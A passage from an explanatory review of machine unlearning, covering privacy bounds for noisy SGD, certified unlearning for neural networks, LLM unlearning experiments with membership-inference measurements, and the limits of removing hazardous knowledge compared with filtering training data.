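*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024), published at ICLR 2025, then removed the convexity requirement from a related problem, the privacy of noisy training itself. The standard analysis assumes that an attacker sees the weights after every step. Each step reveals a little more, so the bound on the privacy loss grows without limit as training continues. In practice, operators often release only the final weights, known as the last iterate.

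If training keeps the weights in a region of diameter $B$, the weights from the runs on $D$ and $D'$ are never more than $B$ apart. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in the last step can hide that gap with a privacy loss of $\alpha B^2/(2\sigma^2)$. This bound doesn't grow as training continues, but it is usually too large to be useful.

Chien and Li obtain a better bound by splitting the run at an intermediate step. Before the split, only the maximum distance between the two runs matters. After it, each step's noise hides part of the gap, as well as the changed record's continuing effect. Spreading the gap over many steps helps because the privacy loss depends on the square of the distance. If the steps didn't stretch the gap, hiding it in ten equal parts would cause a tenth of the privacy loss of hiding it all at once. For a longer run, the split can come later. The gap at the split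 still can't exceed $B$, so the bound stops growing after an initial period.

With a non-convex loss, each step can widen the gap, which limits the benefit of spreading it over many steps. At $\eta = 0.1$ and $L = 1$, a step can widen the gap by 10%, and spreading it over any number of steps reduces the bound on privacy loss by a factor of less than 4.8.

The theorem assumes a bounded region for the weights, a limit on the slope that each record can contribute (gradient clipping) and a Hölder continuous slope:

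$$\lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y)\rVert \le L\lVert x-y\rVert^{\lambda}, \qquad 0 < \lambda \le 1$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the usual smoothness condition. Smaller values also allow some functions whose slope changes infinitely fast at a point, but not functions whose slope jumps. Many networks use the ReLU activation, whose slope jumps, so the theorem doesn't cover them in general. Chien and Li do not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition. As a proof of concept, they estimated the constants for a two-layer network on a small dataset of iris flowers and plotted the resulting bound for a dataset of only five records.

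Theirs was not the first bound of this kind. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had already proved one that requires neither convexity nor any continuity of the slope. They fix $\epsilon$ and bound $\delta$ directly. After many steps with random batches that each contain a fraction $p$ of the data, their limit is

$$\delta \le \frac{p\,\theta}{1-(1-p)\theta}$$

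where $\theta$, between 0 and 1, depends on the noise and the size of the region. If $\theta = 0.5$, batches of 1% give a $\delta$ of about 0.01. With the full dataset at every step, $p = 1$ and $\delta$ is 0.5, no better than relying on the last step's noise alone. The result by Chien and Li improves on that simple bound even with full batches, in exchange for the extra assumption about the slope.

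Both results are about differential privacy, not unlearning. They limit what a trained model reveals about a record, but do not show that further training without the record makes the model reveal less. In the mini-batch paper, Chien and colleagues say it is unclear whether the non-convex result can be extended to unlearning. The stretching is one difficulty, because if the same argument were applied to unlearning steps, its bound would level off above zero and more steps would not improve the certificate.

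### Certified unlearning for neural networks

Other researchers have since proved certificates that hold for any neural network. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) object that setting the noise in Chien's method requires knowing $L$, which practitioners can't easily compute for a modern network. Their method puts no conditions on the loss or on how the operator trained the original model.

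The operator first shrinks the weights, if necessary, so that their length is at most $C_0$. Any two models are then at most $2C_0$ apart. Next, the operator runs noisy training steps on the remaining data, limiting the length of each update, until the noise hides this difference. Ordinary training then restores accuracy. The certificate compares the result with a retrained model that has gone through the same noisy steps, so it doesn't guarantee that either model is accurate.

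Koloskova and colleagues tested networks with about 4,000 weights on MNIST and 20,000 on CIFAR-10. They removed a random 10% of the data at $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The table gives the number of epochs needed on CIFAR-10, including for a variant that limits the length of the weights at every step instead of the length of the update.

| Target accuracy | Retraining | Limited updates | Limited weights |
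|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 40% | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 23 | 24 |

These accuracies are low for CIFAR-10. With a fixed public feature extractor and three trainable layers on top, the method reached 85% accuracy in 9 epochs, about 10% faster than retraining. On the harder CIFAR-100, it reached 60% in 32 epochs, compared with 34 for retraining. Differentially private training never exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, even at $\epsilon = 50$.

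Larger networks are harder for this method because it adds noise to every weight, and the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. Going from 20,000 weights to 4.36 million makes the noise about 15 times as long. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) applied the method to ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88% to below 20% and didn't recover after 300 steps of ordinary training.

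Dolgova and Stich also argue that a procedure with such a certificate can't achieve both good accuracy and a real saving over retraining. The certificate covers every possible starting model, including one with random weights. If the procedure reliably produces a good model from the trained weights, it must therefore do almost as well from random ones, which would make it a faster way to retrain. This casts doubt on the savings in the table, which Koloskova and colleagues attribute to useful information that survives the noise. By this argument, the same procedure should reach 40% accuracy about as quickly from random weights, so running it that way would be a fairer baseline.

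Dolgova and Stich's solution is to add noise to one block of weights at a time and to replace the worst-case distance with an estimate of the actual distance between the original and retrained models. When they removed one class of CIFAR-10 images, test accuracy was 83.4% and unlearning took under a minute, compared with 86.1% and 46 minutes for retraining. The certificate is valid only if the estimate is high enough. They obtained the estimate by training ten pairs of models, so the time saved depends on reusing it for many similar deletions.

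*Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) describes another way to avoid the worst case, by fitting the noise to the record being removed. For models trained with noise, its full certificate covers only ridge regression, a linear method. The method does not yet have the bound it would need to extend to deep networks, on how much each record changes the course of training.

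## 2024 to 2026: language models, private data and hazardous knowledge

A large language model (LLM) is a network with billions of weights that developers train to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text. The assumptions behind certified methods don't hold for LLMs, so researchers use heuristics, and Chien writes that the privacy risks are "assessed only empirically". An experiment, unlike a certificate, covers only the records the researchers chose to delete and the attacks they tried.

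Differential privacy is a possible exception. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) proposes pre-training LLMs on text protected by differential privacy, so that the operator can later delete particular data with a guarantee that depends on $\epsilon$. The developer has to choose this method before training, so it doesn't help with models that have already been trained.

### Unlearning text from pre-training

Most early work on LLM unlearning dealt with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model to a task. An operator can often repeat fine-tuning without the unwanted data, but repeating pre-training, the long first phase, is far too expensive. In *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models*, Yao, Chien and colleagues (2024) therefore tested seven methods for unlearning pre-training data. They asked several companies for samples of such data, and only the developers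 of Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, provided them. The version submitted for review describes attempts to make Yi-6B forget 500 scientific papers, 2,000 code files and 100 books.

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so too many steps ruin the model. Two others train the model to predict wrong tokens, either random ones or the most likely wrong one. The remaining four combine gradient ascent with a second goal, either to keep learning from other text or to stay close to the original model's predictions. The other text can be general or of the same kind as the forget set.

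The researchers had no copy of Yi-6B retrained without the books in the forget set, so they estimated how one would behave. It should predict those books about as well as the original model predicts new books. They measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. The original model had a perplexity of 7.62 on the forget set and 10.11 on books published after 2023, so the target for unlearning was 10.11.

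They also ran a membership inference attack and scored it by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random forgotten passage as more likely to be training data than a random new one. A score of 0.5 means the attack does no better than guessing.

| Forget set | Perplexity before | Target perplexity | Attack score before | Attack score after, across seven methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 3.65 | 3.69 | 0.51 | 0.50 to 0.51 |
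| Code | 2.40 | 3.42 | 0.82 | 0.74 to 0.81 |
| Books | 7.62 | 10.11 | 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

The results for papers show little, because the attack already performed at about chance level before unlearning. For code, the attack still worked well after unlearning. Training the model on the most likely wrong tokens brought perplexity to 3.40, almost exactly the target, but the attack still scored 0.80. The researchers had adjusted the learning rate to reach that target, so the match in perplexity is weak evidence of forgetting.

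Gradient ascent combined with further training on similar text was the least sensitive to the learning rate and the number of steps, and it gave the lowest attack score for books. For code, however, it cut the model's score on a programming test from 16.46% to 2.44%.

Yao and colleagues report that the methods needed less than a hundred-thousandth of the computation of retraining. How close the results came to those of a retrained model remains an estimate. New books may differ from old ones in subject and style, so even a retrained model might not give an attack score of exactly 0.5.

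### Random deletions hide the worst case

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute to repeat, so an experiment can include a real retrained model. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024) used this to examine the usual test of unlearning in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*. Chien was the last author of the paper, which appeared at ICML in 2025.

Researchers usually test unlearning by deleting randomly chosen records and reporting the average leakage. But models tend to memorise unusual records more strongly, and a random sample rarely includes them. In a collection of 535,703 emails from the energy company Enron, Houston's area code, 713, appears 135,307 times, while 484, the code for Allentown, Pennsylvania, appears once. The owner of the Allentown number has the same right to erasure as everyone in Houston, and certified removal covers both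 because it must hold for every record.

Wei and colleagues compared three forget sets of equal size. One was a random sample of emails with phone numbers. Another contained the same emails with each area code changed to the rarest one, so that any difference in leakage had to come from the code. The last contained real emails with the rarest codes. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 records and Llama-2 7B on 50,000, then removed 1% of the records. They measured leakage as

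$$\text{PL} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

If the attack scores 0.6 on the unlearned model and 0.5 on the retrained one, the leakage is 0.2. Dividing by the retrained model's score adjusts for forget sets that are easy to tell apart from the test data even when the model never trained on them. A negative value also reveals the deletion, because it means the unlearned model assigns the forgotten text a lower probability than a retrained model would.

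One attack used the model's loss on the text, and another divided that loss by the text's compressed size. The third, Min-K%, used only the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, since text from the training data tends to contain fewer very unlikely tokens. The table gives some of the Min-K% results for GPT-2.

| Method | Random emails | Same emails, rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
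|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

SCRUB pushes the model away from its original predictions on the forget set while keeping it close to them on other data. It achieved almost nothing in this test. Every method was limited to the equivalent of only about ten passes over the forget set, so the scores show how well the methods work when unlearning must be quick.

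Leakage was at least 20% higher for rare identifiers in most combinations of six methods, three attacks, three datasets and two models. In two of the datasets, the rare identifiers were email domains and years of judgment in cases before the European Court of Human Rights. "Minority" means any under-represented value in the data, so the experiments don't directly measure the risk to ethnic or other demographic groups.

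The GPT-2 rows also suggest that the gap originated before unlearning. Rare emails already leaked more than random ones, and Langevin unlearning roughly halved the leakage for both, so the rare emails remained more exposed.

There were exceptions with Llama-2. After gradient ascent, the Min-K% score was −0.625 for random emails and −0.517 for real emails with rare codes, so the ordinary records were easier to spot. Some of the percentage increases also make the problem look larger than it is. With another method, leakage changed from −0.005 to 0.065, which the researchers report as a rise of 1,400%.

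They propose reporting the worst of the three results. By that standard, Langevin unlearning gave the best balance between privacy and the model's ability to predict text, while gradient ascent could ruin a model within two epochs. This result is experimental because the proven bound for such networks is too loose to use. Langevin unlearning also adds noise during the original training, so some of the protection may exist before anything is deleted. Even then, in one attack on Llama-2, leakage was 0.033 for random emails and 0.180 for the same emails with a rare code.

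### Inferring a deleted fact from related facts

A fact deleted from an LLM may still be recoverable from related facts that the model retains. If an LLM no longer states that Mount Fuji is a volcano, but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, a user can infer that it is a volcano. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025), which Chien co-authored, measured this problem.

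They represent a fact as a triple $e$, such as (Paris, capital of, France), and the model's beliefs as a network of triples $G$, each with a confidence value. A judge $f$ rates how strongly the network supports $e$. A method achieves $\gamma$-knowledge unlearning if

$$f(G, e) \le \gamma$$

where $G$ is the network after unlearning. A lower $\gamma$ means that the fact is harder to infer.

Nobody can list all the knowledge in an LLM, so the researchers examined the part most likely to matter. They took 200 target facts per model from YAGO3-10, a database of over a million facts. Starting from the subject of each target, they asked the model about possible connections, which it answered with "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept a connection if the answer was "Yes" and the uncertainty was at most one bit, the uncertainty of an even choice between two answers. They then followed these connections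 for up to three steps, looking for paths to the target's object.

Another LLM, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how well these connections supported the target fact. It had to ignore its own knowledge. The final score is the average proportional fall in this rating after unlearning, so a fall from 4 to 1 scores 0.75. For comparison, the researchers also calculated the score from the model's answer about the target fact alone.

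In one case, the model's uncertainty about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto had risen from 0.252 to 1.127 bits. The model still connected the firm with Brookfield Office Properties, and that company with the building, so the judge could infer the deleted fact.

The researchers tested five methods on Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, changing either all the weights or a small set of added ones. The selected results show how much the scores depend on the set-up. The last column gives the proportion of unchanged answers about nearby, unrelated facts.

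| Model and method | Score from target fact alone | Score with related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB, added weights, sentences | 0.211 | 0.033 | 99.7% |
| Llama, SCRUB, all weights, questions | 0.959 | 0.658 | 14.5% |
| Llama, NPO, added weights, questions | 0.690 | 0.585 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, NegGrad+, all weights, sentences | 0.702 | 0.534 | 84.8% |

NPO lowers the probability of the forgotten text relative to the original model, and NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on other data. In most settings, including related facts lowered the score by at least 20%. No setting that left at least 80% of nearby answers unchanged scored above 0.585. Higher scores usually came with damage to the surrounding knowledge, because the facts that support a deleted fact are often true and useful themselves.

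The judge's ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students on 50 examples, though the judge sometimes missed multi-step inferences. The rule against outside knowledge makes the test reproducible, but real users can combine a model's answers with what they already know, so the score may understate how easily someone could recover a fact.

### Removing data and removing knowledge

In the abstract of a 2026 talk at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, Chien calls knowledge unlearning "significantly different from unlearning for privacy" and mentions a recent attempt to formalise it. The abstract doesn't name a paper, but the attempt may be the definition of $\gamma$-knowledge unlearning, which Chien co-wrote.

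Data removal and knowledge removal can require opposite results. Suppose someone asks for the deletion of one web page that describes Mount Fuji as a volcano. Thousands of other pages contain the same fact, so a model retrained without that page would still identify Mount Fuji as a volcano. After unlearning, the model should still do so if the aim is data removal, but not if the aim is knowledge removal. *Machine Unlearning of Pre-trained Large Language Models* uses a similar case to criticise training on random tokens. If the operator must delete one of two identical passages and keep the other, a retrained model would still predict the passage well, so random guessing is the wrong target.

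Researchers have not settled on one standard for LLM unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) describes its aim as removing knowledge but still takes a retrained model as its ideal. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) separates the two problems. Its "scope unlearning" groups all the passages that express the same piece of knowledge for a given task and aims to remove the whole group, though someone still has to decide which passages belong in it.

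*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) requires that, for any query, the probability of an answer revealing the target knowledge stay below a small limit while the model's general ability stays about the same. This requirement drops the comparison with retraining and is closer to what a developer wants for dangerous information, but testing a finite set of questions cannot establish that it holds for every query. Because it applies only to answers, a system could also meet it by blocking them while the information remains in the weights.

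A 2025 expert roundtable held by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organisation, drew a similar distinction between approximate unlearning, which changes the weights to remove information, and suppression, which uses further training or filters to stop information from reaching the user (FPF, 2025). Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that removal does not ensure suppression, because a generative model can produce similar content from what it learned elsewhere.

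### What a certificate would do for hazardous knowledge

Suppose a developer could certify unlearning in an LLM with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, and unlearned 100 documents about a dangerous laboratory technique. If other papers and textbooks in the remaining data cover the technique, perhaps 90% of retrained models could still answer a question about it. Under the certificate, the failure rate after unlearning can be at most $e^{0.1}$ times the 10% failure rate of retrained models, or about 11%. At least 89% of unlearned models must therefore still answer correctly, so the developer could not remove the knowledge without violating the certificate.

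The result is much better if the 100 documents are the only source. If 1% of retrained models answer correctly by luck, at most 1.1% of unlearned models can do so. To get this result, the developer would have to find every document that contains the information and enough of the material from which a model could infer it. A forget set that large would also make the certificate harder to obtain, because the initial bound for Langevin unlearning grows with the square of the number of deleted records.

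The certificate also applies only to the model immediately after unlearning. If someone later fine-tunes the model on documents about the technique, it can learn the information again. A search tool can also put the same documents in the prompt, which gives the model the information without changing its weights. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) call this *UnUnlearning* in their paper of that name. They argue that even exact unlearning can't control what a model does with information in its prompt, so operators also need to filter content while the model is in use.

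### Filtering data before training

A developer can instead leave hazardous documents out of the training data. This produces the kind of model that certified unlearning is meant to approximate, so no proof of closeness is needed. Experiments with models trained on filtered data are therefore a good guide to what perfect data removal could achieve.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about the subject, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, performing over ten times better than existing methods applied after training. But they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt,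 as expected from Shumailov and colleagues' argument.

This is strong evidence for filtering when hazardous material is concentrated in documents that a developer can recognise. But filtering can't fix a model that has already been trained, so a developer who discovers a new hazard after training would have to repeat pre-training. Unlearning can be applied to the finished model, and knowledge unlearning can also target facts that a model would still learn if it were retrained without particular documents.

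Stanford AI Lab's *Machine Unlearning in 2024* makes a practical case for using unlearning to correct a model's harmful knowledge, even without formal guarantees. Erasing data on request is a legal obligation, while correcting harmful knowledge is closer to improving accuracy or reducing toxic output. Developers already handle those problems without formal guarantees, releasing models they consider safe enough. The article cites WMDP, a benchmark that tests models on hazardous knowledge, as a way to measure progress.

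Newer methods also target knowledge beyond the exact text in the forget set. *Erasing Without Remembering* (2026) introduces PERMU, which lowers the probability of all tokens associated with an answer. In tests on several datasets, including WMDP, with models of 1.3 to 13 billion weights, PERMU improved forgetting of the target data by up to 50.40% and of implicit knowledge by up to 40.73%.

For this use, the test matters as much as the unlearning method. *GONE* (2026) checks whether a model has forgotten a fact by asking about it directly, in different words, and through questions that require several steps of reasoning. A developer who asked only the direct question could conclude that the model had lost a dangerous capability when only its answer to that wording had changed.
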